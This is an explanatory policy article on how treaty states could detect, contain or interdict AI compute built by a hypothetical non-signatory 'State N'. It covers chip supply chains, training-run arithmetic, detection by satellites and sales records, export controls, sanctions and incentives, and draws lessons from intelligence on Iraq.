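# Diplomatic Containment and Targeted Interdiction of AI Compute in a State Outside a Treaty

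## What does it mean for a state to build AI compute outside a treaty?

In AI policy, compute means the chips used to train and run AI models and the calculations done on them. Several researchers have proposed that governments limit it by agreement, roughly as they limit enriched uranium. Members of a compute treaty would cap the size of training runs, count their chips and let inspectors check how the chips were used. Some states would stay out, and others might join and later leave. If a state outside the treaty keeps buying or making chips, members have two broad ways to respond. Diplomatic containment means slowing or reversing that state's compute programme without force, by denying it inputs, imposing sanctions, offering benefits and negotiating. Targeted interdiction means using seizure, sabotage or strikes to stop particular shipments, machines or facilities outside the acting state's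 jurisdiction, without the target's consent.

### Why governments would count chips

Training a large model takes algorithms, data, skilled people and chips. Algorithms can be sent by email, data costs almost nothing to copy, and researchers can move abroad. But chips are physical and expensive, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them.

Very few companies can make AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases much of its case for a treaty on that fact. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the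 only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate production of the specialised memory. China has its own supply chain, which Scher and colleagues describe as emerging.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compares the AI chip supply chain with the nuclear trade. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that restrict nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making an AI chip have only one manufacturer, and these companies are based in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield and co-authors also estimate that top AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a government could control them without restricting the chips used in phones and cars.

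Chips also age, and MIRI, in a later post on states outside its proposed treaty, expects an outsider's stock to shrink as chips break and become obsolete. Belfield similarly argues that a company unable to buy each new generation soon stops being competitive. But chips become obsolete only if the frontier keeps moving. If a treaty freezes it, a working chip stays about as useful as it was on the day of the freeze, and the stock shrinks only as chips break.

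Governments care about what a model can do, and compute is only an approximate measure of that. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year as algorithms improve. They would therefore restrict research as well as chips, a step they admit is normally a bad idea. Belfield accepts that the case for controlling compute would be much weaker if developers found much better algorithms or learned to spread training across many small sites.

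### No treaty, and two proposals for one

No compute treaty was in force in December 2026. The United States and China have discussed other AI issues. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November the two presidents agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither understanding limits chips or training. In the week of the November meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

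Leicht and Singer reported in September, in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), that Beijing had rejected the idea of slowing down and that President Trump had indicated no interest in it. Singer thought China's position might well change if its companies began to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

The treaty exists only in proposals, and the two that matter most here differ in how much they would require of states outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues have written a full draft text. Members of a coalition led by the United States and China, each with a veto, would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a run's size is the total number of these operations.) For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit code and data for review, use only approved techniques and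 get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP.

The draft would also require members to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and list it in a register within 120 days. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days. An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Sixteen of those chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would come near that limit.

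These limits are tight. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, three times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure to leave room for better algorithms, and they describe their numbers as guesses. Under one definition in the draft, anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. On that reading, a government outside the treaty could expose itself to sabotage, seizure or force, which the draft calls Protective Actions, even if it only wanted a good model in its own language.

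Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is milder and contains no provision for force. An international AI agency would set safeguards and check compliance, and members would not export large quantities of top chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The agreement is modeled on Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts nuclear exports to states under international safeguards. A state that refused safeguards would lose its supply of chips until it complied.

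Belfield lists several objections to withholding chips. It rewards smugglers and gives states a reason to build their own industry. It divides the world into states allowed a dangerous capability and states denied it, an old complaint about the NPT, and large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it. China could see it as another hostile act. Belfield replies that the existing American export controls already have these drawbacks, and that his agreement would at least offer a way back in. This reply is more convincing for China, which the controls were written to shut out, than for a country that can still buy chips under licence.

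### The arithmetic of a training run

How fast a state could cross any of these thresholds depends on how many chips it has and how fast they run. An H100 can in principle perform 989 trillion operations a second, but in a real run chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose they achieve 40% of the maximum. One chip then performs 989×10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 operations in a day, or about 3.4×10^19. Reaching 10^24 operations would therefore take roughly 29,000 chip-days, which could be 29,000 chips running for a day or 1,000 chips running for a month.

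| Size of run (FLOP) | Chip-days | Time on 16 chips | Time on 1,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 290 | 18 days | 7 hours | 2 |
| 10^24 | 29,000 | 5 years | 29 days | 163 |
| 10^26 | 2.9 million | 500 years | 8 years | 16,300 |
| 5×10^26 | 14.6 million | 2,500 years | 40 years | 81,300 |

This explains why the register's threshold is 16 chips. An owner just under that threshold would need five years to complete a banned run, and by then the result would have little value. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed. Together these assumptions, which they call realistic but optimistic, multiply each chip's output by 2.5. The same adjustment applies to every figure in the table.

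A hypothetical country, State N, has 5,000 H100-equivalents and adds 1,000 a month. Its stock is already more than 300 times the MIRI draft's registration threshold. It could finish a 10^24 FLOP training run in six days. In 180 days it could finish a run of 3×10^25 FLOP, thirty times the proposed ban threshold.

State N looks much weaker when compared with the leading companies. To train a model with 5×10^26 FLOP in 180 days, it would need about 81,300 chips. At its present pace, the missing 76,300 would take more than six years to arrive, or longer if some of them had to replace broken chips. A year-long run would need only 40,000. Money is probably a smaller obstacle. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that one American data centre with the equivalent of 700,000 H100s has a capital cost of $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent. At that price,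 capacity for the 180-day run would cost State N about $4 billion, although a buyer under embargo would pay more.

State N's run of 5×10^26 FLOP would be about the size of the one behind Grok 4, which Epoch AI's summary of its findings lists as the largest known model. Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch AI's database, has since put a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4×10^26 FLOP in December 2026, so State N's run would be a little over half the size of the largest known. There may be larger runs, because about half of the notable models in the database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest.

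The 5×10^26 FLOP threshold may also be too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post of 5 December, backslashN (2026) cited a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and asked what was left of agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. A commenter pointed out that the statement covered most of the Claude models released that year, so the strongest may have used more. Even so, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs only 16,300 chips for 180 days, and State N would own that many within a year. Better algorithms would also reduce the number of chips needed. If the threefold annual gain continued and State N shared in it, in a year it could match the results of today's 5×10^26 FLOP run with 27,100 chips instead of 81,300.

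These quantities are small by industry standards. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre in August 2024 held about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the size of the largest has doubled every seven months since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. State N adds 3,000 a quarter. In a race without treaty limits, it would fall further behind every month, and nobody would have much reason to stop it.

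Once treaty members have agreed to train nothing above 10^24 FLOP, even a slow builder outside the treaty is gaining on them. With 5,000 chips, it can already train models that exceed their limit. The members would still have far more chips, and whatever models they had trained before the freeze. But under a stricter limit, a smaller outside programme can worry them.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how this affects the treaty's survival. In the scenario he treats as representative, a non-signatory that had been well behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building data centers to house them. Members then want to be free to stay ahead, so the treaty has to release them in time. MIRI lists other ways an outsider can weaken an agreement without training a dangerous model. It can hire members' researchers or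 host work that members' companies are not allowed to do at home. Its own companies can undercut members' companies because they have no compliance costs. Monitoring the outsider also costs money that small members may not want to spend.

### Three kinds of outsider

State N is a small importer with no nuclear weapons. It makes no advanced chips, so its programme depends on monthly deliveries. If they stop, it is left with 5,000 chips, which will gradually break down. Most treaty proposals are written with this kind of state in mind. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have all signed, and that the states outside have some capability, but much less than the signatories. MIRI argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, an outsider would find it virtually impossible to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

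Export denial can slow a nuclear-armed power that makes its own chips but cannot cut it off, and its weapons change the possible consequences of attacking its data centres. China is such a power, and whether it would be outside depends on the treaty. It is a founding member in the MIRI draft, while Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely. China is currently well behind the United States in AI compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's AI compute has gone to China since 2022, against 72% to the United States. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Bessent told CNBC that the Chinese were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they may still buy, as they try to build up their own industry,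 and that they were "probably many years behind". He was defending his government's policy, but the Horinger estimate also suggests that China is behind.

The hardest case may be a former member that leaves with its hardware. MIRI regards leavers as an outsized risk because the coalition would include the countries that hold most of the world's AI chips. A state that left with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a 5×10^26 FLOP run in under five months, and refusing to sell it more chips would make no difference in that time. Scher and colleagues would address this by requiring twelve months' notice, during which the departing state would give up its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable. They acknowledge this would be difficult in practice. North Korea left the NPT to pursue nuclear weapons, and the sanctions that followed did not stop it.

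Finke would set the notice period at four months, about as long as the fastest large data-centre build so far has taken, so that members could respond to an outsider like State N before it caught up. No single notice period can protect against both threats, because the coalition needs a long one to guard against members who leave, while each member needs a short one to respond to outsiders. One threat can also lead to the other, since an importer that gets close enough to the limit gives members a reason to leave.

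### Where containment ends

Jurisdiction and consent distinguish containment from interdiction. A government is policing its own companies when it refuses an export licence, orders a cloud provider to close State N's account, or forbids its banks to handle the payments. Customs officers who open a crate in their own port are enforcing their own country's law. All of this is containment, as are the offers and negotiations that go with it. The American restrictions on chips in overseas data centres are also containment to the extent that they work through conditions on the seller, even though the chips are in another country.

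Interdiction starts when a government acts outside its own jurisdiction without the target's agreement. For example, its navy might board a ship at sea and take the cargo, its hackers might damage a data centre's cooling system, or its aircraft might destroy the building. If a third country seizes the same cargo in its own harbour, even at another government's request, it is applying its own law, so the act is containment.

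Whether a measure counts as containment or interdiction does not depend on how much harm it does. A broad embargo is containment, even though it can hurt far more people than the seizure of one shipment.

Whether an action is containment or sabotage sometimes depends on what the buyer knew. Belfield describes a chip with a small extra processor that needs a fresh signed certificate from an outside party. Without the certificate, the chip slows down or stops. If State N buys such chips on those terms and the supplier later withholds the certificate, this is containment, because State N accepted the condition. If the supplier's government had the switch built in secretly and used it once the chips were running in State N, it would be sabotage, even though the machines would stop in the same way.

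## How could other governments tell how far the state has got?

Treaty members have to know how far State N has got before they can contain it or interdict its programme. Progress could mean the chips it owns, the training it has done on them, or what the resulting models can do. Most of what governments can observe is the chips, although they mostly fear the models.

The number of chips a state has, the amount of training it has done and the capability of its models don't always rise together. State N could use its 5,000 chips to run a chatbot for its civil servants all year and train nothing, or it could use them to finish a 10^24 FLOP training run in six days. It could also get a very capable model without any training, by downloading or stealing someone else's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

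Chips take up physical space, which *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) gives as one of the main reasons for building verification around compute. Training and capability are harder to observe, so outsiders usually have to infer them from the chips or find somebody who will tell them.

### From sales records to cooling towers

Chip makers know whom they sold to, and export licences and customs declarations record where the goods were meant to go. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the rest, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too. About a million chips would then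 be unaccounted for, which roughly limits the size of the largest hidden cluster in the world. This limit is of little help in assessing State N, because it is 200 times the number of chips the state owns.

Other governments may also know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15% of those chips, although it looked only for large sites. Sales records can also end at the first resale, for instance when a trading company in a third country buys the servers and ships them on. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

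Once the chips are installed, analysts can look for the data centre in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this works reliably for sites above about 10 megawatts, which is roughly what 10,000 H100-equivalents draw. Analysts look for cooling towers, which are rare on small buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, against 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre hall stands out. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

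| H100-equivalents at one site | Power draw | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common | Time to train 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Ordinary commercial buildings | 290 days |

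State N's 5,000 chips would draw about 5 megawatts, which is below the limit even if they are all in one building. If they were spread over five sites, each site would need the kind of chillers a hospital has, and each could on its own complete a run at the MIRI draft's ceiling in a month.

Electricity records have similar limits. AI chips run day and night, so their load is flat, while an office building's rises and falls. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have flat loads, and the US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States alone, some as large as 500 megawatts. State N's utility would also be very unlikely to give its records to a foreign government, and those records would not cover power the state generates on site.

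All these limits assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could have secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the top of that range would be difficult to achieve.

How much other governments can tell depends heavily on when they start looking. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a seabed data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Once running, such a site would be very hard to find. In most open coastal water, currents would disperse its 150 to 200 megawatts of heat until the surface warmed by less than it varies naturally. A listening buoy would have to float within about 5 to 20 km of the site, usually inside the state's territorial waters, and the mains hum it picked up could also come from ships or wind farms.

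Building and maintaining the site would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cable, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables required. Satellites can follow these ships. Repair ships would also have to keep returning, since large training runs can be interrupted often. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Teague and colleagues conclude that a mine or a disguised factory on land would be an easier place to hide. Land sites leave fewer traces during construction, though they may be easier to find afterwards.

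Because of difficulties like these, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. In the 2025 edition, they add that satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is for AI.

### Customers, messages and informants

If State N rents computing power from a cloud provider abroad, the chips never pass through its customs, draw on its grid or appear in images of its territory. Other governments can use the provider's customer records instead. These records are also the closest thing to a direct measure of training, because the number of chips rented and the hours billed set an upper limit on the FLOP the customer could have used.

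But the bill does not show what the customer computed, or who was behind the customer. Ten front companies could each rent 100 chips for a month and together have enough compute for a 10^24 FLOP run. Splitting a run between distant sites makes it less efficient, since the chips have to exchange data constantly, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) notes that developers are having growing success with it. A provider outside the treaty would have no duty to keep such records or share them.

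A foreign government is likely to learn the programme's purpose and progress only from people and their messages. Intercepted communications might include test results or a minister's instructions to the laboratory. A careful state can defeat interception by encrypting its traffic or keeping the team on an isolated network, and it can plant false messages.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) ranks whistleblowers first among eight ways to uncover or prevent covert projects. Scher suggests paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. The SEC gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also promise asylum to a whistleblower's family. The people who can advance frontier AI plausibly number in the thousands or tens of thousands, so intelligence agencies could track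 many of them individually. Informants will become less useful as AI systems take over the research, because fewer people will know enough to report it.

Scher thinks AI research is harder to find than past weapons programmes. About half the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents, half the MIRI draft's registration threshold, to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

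*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap but flood the results with disinformation and noise, so human sources will matter more. But counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where case officers will operate, which would make those sources harder to reach.

### Why slow growth is hard to judge

State N receives a delivery of 1,000 chips every month. Each delivery could be for a university or a telecoms company, and no month looks different from the one before.

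Even a small undercount of State N's chips can delay warning by months. State N will own enough chips for a 180-day run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over 11 months. Analysts who saw only four in five of its chips would estimate that date about four months too late. By the date they estimated, State N could be two-thirds of the way through the run.

Better algorithms can cause a much larger error. The estimate that State N must wait six years for a 180-day run of 5×10^26 FLOP assumes that algorithms do not improve. If they improve threefold a year and State N keeps up, it needs fewer chips for the same result as its stock grows, and it has enough after about 15 months, at roughly 20,000 chips. If they improve only twofold a year, it has enough after about 20 months. Analysts who counted every chip correctly could therefore be wrong by about five months if they misjudged the rate of improvement,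 and by about five years if they assumed there was none.

### Can rivals see the right things?

The same problem lies behind an objection to MAIM, the thesis that rival powers deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The threat works only if each side can see when the other is getting close. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to doubt that they can:

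- Chips, compute and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, because a new algorithm or a better use of data can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models, and its release in January 2025 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations.
- Progress may come in bursts, too fast for intelligence agencies to notice and governments to respond. A state that fears this has a reason to attack early, on poor evidence.
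- Development goes on in many laboratories and at many sites, which stretches the agencies that have to watch them.
- The spying needed to monitor a rival looks much like the spying needed to steal its models. Each side would answer with secrecy and disinformation, and a botched operation could itself start a crisis.

Rapid progress is probably the least of these worries with State N, which builds slowly. Spying on it may be less provocative than spying on a superpower, since members would have little reason to steal models worse than their own. Unreliable indicators of progress and scattered sites remain serious problems, for the reasons the arithmetic above suggests.

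Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply in defence of MAIM, which Hendrycks helped to devise. They say poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That may be true, but it doesn't make a rival's progress easier to see. They also say that, in most projections, fully automated AI research would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Otherwise, they rely mainly on transparency: checks on where chips are, AI-assisted inspections of data centres, and continuing talks about what would provoke sabotage. States would need a strong reason to accept such intrusion, and Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would provide one.

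Harack, Trager and colleagues find in *Verification for International AI Governance* that outsiders cannot reliably learn in detail what a state is computing, and that methods needing its cooperation, such as inspections, have far more potential. But State N has not agreed to cooperate. Hendrycks and Khoja would take a rival's refusal of transparency and hardening of its sites as confirmation of hostile intentions. A government may have other reasons to keep inspectors out, such as military secrets or resentment of a treaty it had no part in writing, and other governments have misread that kind of evasiveness before.

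### Iraq, missed and then misjudged

In the 1980s Iraq built a large uranium enrichment programme without the outside world understanding what it was doing. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited the sites Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong. Iraq's main method was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient, so few people were looking for it.

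When the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991, ten years after Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor, the American target list included two Iraqi nuclear sites. United Nations inspectors later found more than twenty, according to the US Air Force's own survey of the campaign. The inspectors found the sites because Iraq had to let them in after losing the war, and because a defector told them what to look for.

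In October 2002 American intelligence agencies made the opposite error, judging that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. An important piece of evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which CIA analysts believed were for enrichment centrifuges. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely to be for artillery rockets, and they were right. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. American investigators later concluded that the programme had ended in 1991. The war killed almost 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

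The earlier miss contributed to the false alarm. Analysts who had underestimated Iraq once were inclined to assume the worst, and they took its long record of obstructing inspectors as a sign that it was still hiding something.

The tubes are a fair comparison for AI chips because both have innocent uses. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which American officials see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it is surging ahead, and sabotage what is actually a national cloud computing project. It adds that failing to detect a real surge could be just as grave, since the other side might reach superintelligence first.

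How the two errors compare for State N depends on its size and on what members do about it. While the programme is small, they can usually correct a miss, because a cluster they overlook in March will probably still be there in June. That margin shrinks as State N approaches the size of run they fear. A false alarm costs relatively little if the response was to hold up an export licence, which the government can grant later. If the response was an air strike, it cannot undo the deaths. (How likely the threat must be before a government acts is a further question.)

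Both cases also bear on Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal, because they show that inspecting only State N's declared data centres would not be enough. The inspectors who saw only declared sites missed the programme, while those who could go almost anywhere in 2003 reached the right answer and were ignored. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so.

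### How long the tools would take

Inspectors with access could start at once, because counting chips by hand and installing cameras needs no new technology, according to Scher and Thiergart. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes a similar case for inspectors who can examine the hardware and question the staff.

Less intrusive tools will take longer to develop. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. One of the quickest to develop was a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks what the chip is doing. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computing were not yet verifiable, but would be after five years of serious effort.

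That effort has only just begun. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, reported that most of the promising technologies had no working prototype and that, even by optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world were working on them. It advised American intelligence agencies to develop their own ways to monitor foreign compute, since a deal might come before the tools were ready.

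At its present rate, State N will have 29,000 chips in two years and 65,000 in five. Most of these tools would need its consent, but suppliers could build a location check into every chip they sell it from now on, though its first 5,000 chips would not have one. A chip with the check would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the time the replies took would show roughly where it was. The check depends on a secret key inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

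## How does diplomatic containment work?

Members can start to contain State N before they know exactly how far its AI programme has advanced, because they can lift most of the measures if their assessment proves wrong. Some measures slow the programme by keeping chips, machines or expertise away from it. Others change what the government gains or loses by continuing. Refusing to sell chips can do both, since a promise to resume sales gives State N a reason to bargain.

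### Following a chip through the supply chain

Denial is most effective where one or two companies carry out an entire step of the supply chain and their governments belong to the treaty. MIRI and Scher et al. describe several such steps, along with a separate, less advanced supply chain in China.

| Step | Who controls it | What denial achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip | Mostly Nvidia and other American companies; Huawei in China | Little by itself, since China has its own designers and small importers buy finished chips |
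| Printing the circuits | ASML, in the Netherlands, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines | Keeps new factories from making the most advanced chips |
| Other factory tools | Mainly American, Japanese and Dutch companies | Limits how many chips a factory can make, and how good they are |
| Making the processor | TSMC, in Taiwan, mostly in two or three plants; SMIC in China | Leaves a country that has designs but no factory without chips |
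| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Leaves processors waiting for data, even in a country that can make them |
| Assembling servers | Dell, HPE and Supermicro in the United States, Lenovo in China, and others | Stops direct sales, though buyers can try resellers |
| Renting out chips | Cloud companies in many countries, the largest of them American | Closes the main way round an import ban |

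State N buys finished servers, so members would mostly refuse sales and watch resellers. China already makes some of its own chips, so factory tools are the more important thing to withhold from it. Alan Estevez, who ran American export controls under President Biden, defended his own policy in remarks published by the law firm Covington (2026), saying that Chinese chipmakers were a couple of generations behind and that the controls on tools were holding them back.

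The MIRI draft restricts chipmaking equipment more tightly than AI chips. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial. Even members would need the unanimous consent of the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to import chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues reason that a chip is useful for a few years, whereas a factory can produce chips for many. Without the consent requirement, a country could join the treaty, build a chip industry and then leave.

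Denial affects the chips State N already has only by stopping it from replacing them as they fail. If deliveries ended tomorrow and its 5,000 chips failed at a rate of 10% a year, it would take more than 30 years before State N had too few to finish a 10^24 FLOP run in 180 days. At 30% a year, it would still take nearly ten years.

Members also cannot recall models that companies have already released. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of which anyone can download. Their draft would bar members from modifying such models with more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. State N could do that much training on its own chips in about 14 hours.

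### Rented chips

A country that cannot import chips may still be able to rent them abroad, which export officials call remote access. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, restricted remote access in November. BIS (2026) explained that the rule is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on chip shipments.

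*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The restriction still applies after the sale if the owner starts renting the chips to such customers. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence.

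"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An H100 rates 15,824 units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. Operators have to add up the performance of data centres that are linked to work as one. A customer using slightly less than the threshold could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in 39 days. That may be tolerable if the aim is to keep China from training frontier models, but a treaty with MIRI's ceiling would need a much lower threshold, since 163 H100s could reach that ceiling in 180 days.

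Scher and colleagues would instead let non-members rent chips in member states, because inspectors would already be watching those chips for prohibited training. They add that members could ban such rentals, or even the use of finished models over the internet, if monitoring proved insufficient. Unlike a ban, supervised renting lets State N's universities and hospitals get computing power without giving its government a reason to buy more chips. It only works if inspectors can tell permitted work from training, and the tools for doing that without people on site are years away.

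### Expertise, money and markets

State N also needs people who can train models. Under the MIRI draft, members would forbid their companies and citizens to fund, host, supervise, teach or equip banned research anywhere. If a company in one country hired an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, each government would be responsible for stopping the part that happens on its territory. MIRI also wants researchers to know that they risk arrest if they move abroad to evade the ban.

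There is some precedent for controlling the spread of expertise. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it, even within the United States. In 1994, governments also founded the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills. MIRI proposes funded research positions for AI developers whose work the treaty would end, which would also make them more expensive for State N to hire.

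Trade and financial sanctions work less directly. Members can freeze the state's foreign assets, stop their banks from handling its payments or refuse to buy its exports. These measures are unlikely to stop State N from paying for chips. At Epoch AI's figure of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the data centre, 1,000 chips a month would cost about $600 million a year. Most governments that wanted an AI programme badly enough could cover that by cutting other spending. Sanctions are more likely to work if they convince the government, or the businesses it depends on, that the programme isn't worth the wider economic damage.

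MIRI would also ban imports of AI services from non-members. If State N sold a popular chatbot abroad, the ban would take away revenue that might pay for its next model. If State N had few foreign customers, the ban would hardly slow it down, but would still protect members' companies from a competitor with no compliance costs. The ban may do more to keep members in the treaty than to change State N's policy.

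A visa ban on ministers and their families is a personal penalty, but a ban on engineers can work against the treaty's aims. It stops them from learning in members' laboratories, yet it also keeps them at home, where the programme can employ them. This would be a particular problem for a coalition that hopes some of those engineers will come forward as informants and ask for asylum.

### What members can offer

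All the measures so far make staying outside the treaty less attractive. Members can also reduce a state's need for its own AI programme. MIRI proposes letting countries that join use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Its draft exempts most research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, so members could share those applications as well.

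State N has the equivalent of 5,000 H100s. Companies own about 20 million frontier AI chips, so members could match State N's whole stock with roughly one chip in 4,000. A hospital or tax office would notice little difference between using a server in its own capital and using one abroad, except perhaps a slight delay.

The one large difference for the government would be that somebody else could switch the server off. A promise of supervised access is worth much less to a state that expects to quarrel with the countries providing it. Members could reduce the fear of being cut off by signing long contracts or putting the machines in a country that both sides trust, but they cannot remove it without giving up the control that makes the offer safe for them.

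Technical aid would help small countries with the practical demands of joining. They would have to locate their chips, house them in declared facilities and help pay for monitoring. MIRI proposes that richer members share the costs, and expects the United States and China to do much of the early work. In Belfield's scheme, the agency that checks compliance would also promote access to AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy.

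None of this helps much if State N is building chips because it fears a neighbour. It would then want security assurances, such as a promise of help if attacked or limits on the neighbour's military AI. Scher and colleagues mention security as a possible benefit of membership, but their articles contain no commitment to defend anyone. The closest provision bars members from using Protective Actions to seize territory or change a government. A state that fears either outcome would take only modest comfort from this, because the promise comes from the countries that might attack it.

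MIRI is also not quite consistent about who gets these benefits. It lists access to the clusters as a reason to join, but under the draft, non-members could rent monitored chips in member states. Joining would mainly add the right to own chips, which weakens the case for it. This might not matter if the aim is to stop State N from building, because a non-member that rents is less of a worry than one that builds.

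### Does everyone have to join?

MIRI writes of its treaty that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker", but Scher and colleagues, from the same organisation, write that a halt "must extend to all countries" to be effective. Both can be true only if the treaty's members can impose the halt on states that don't join.

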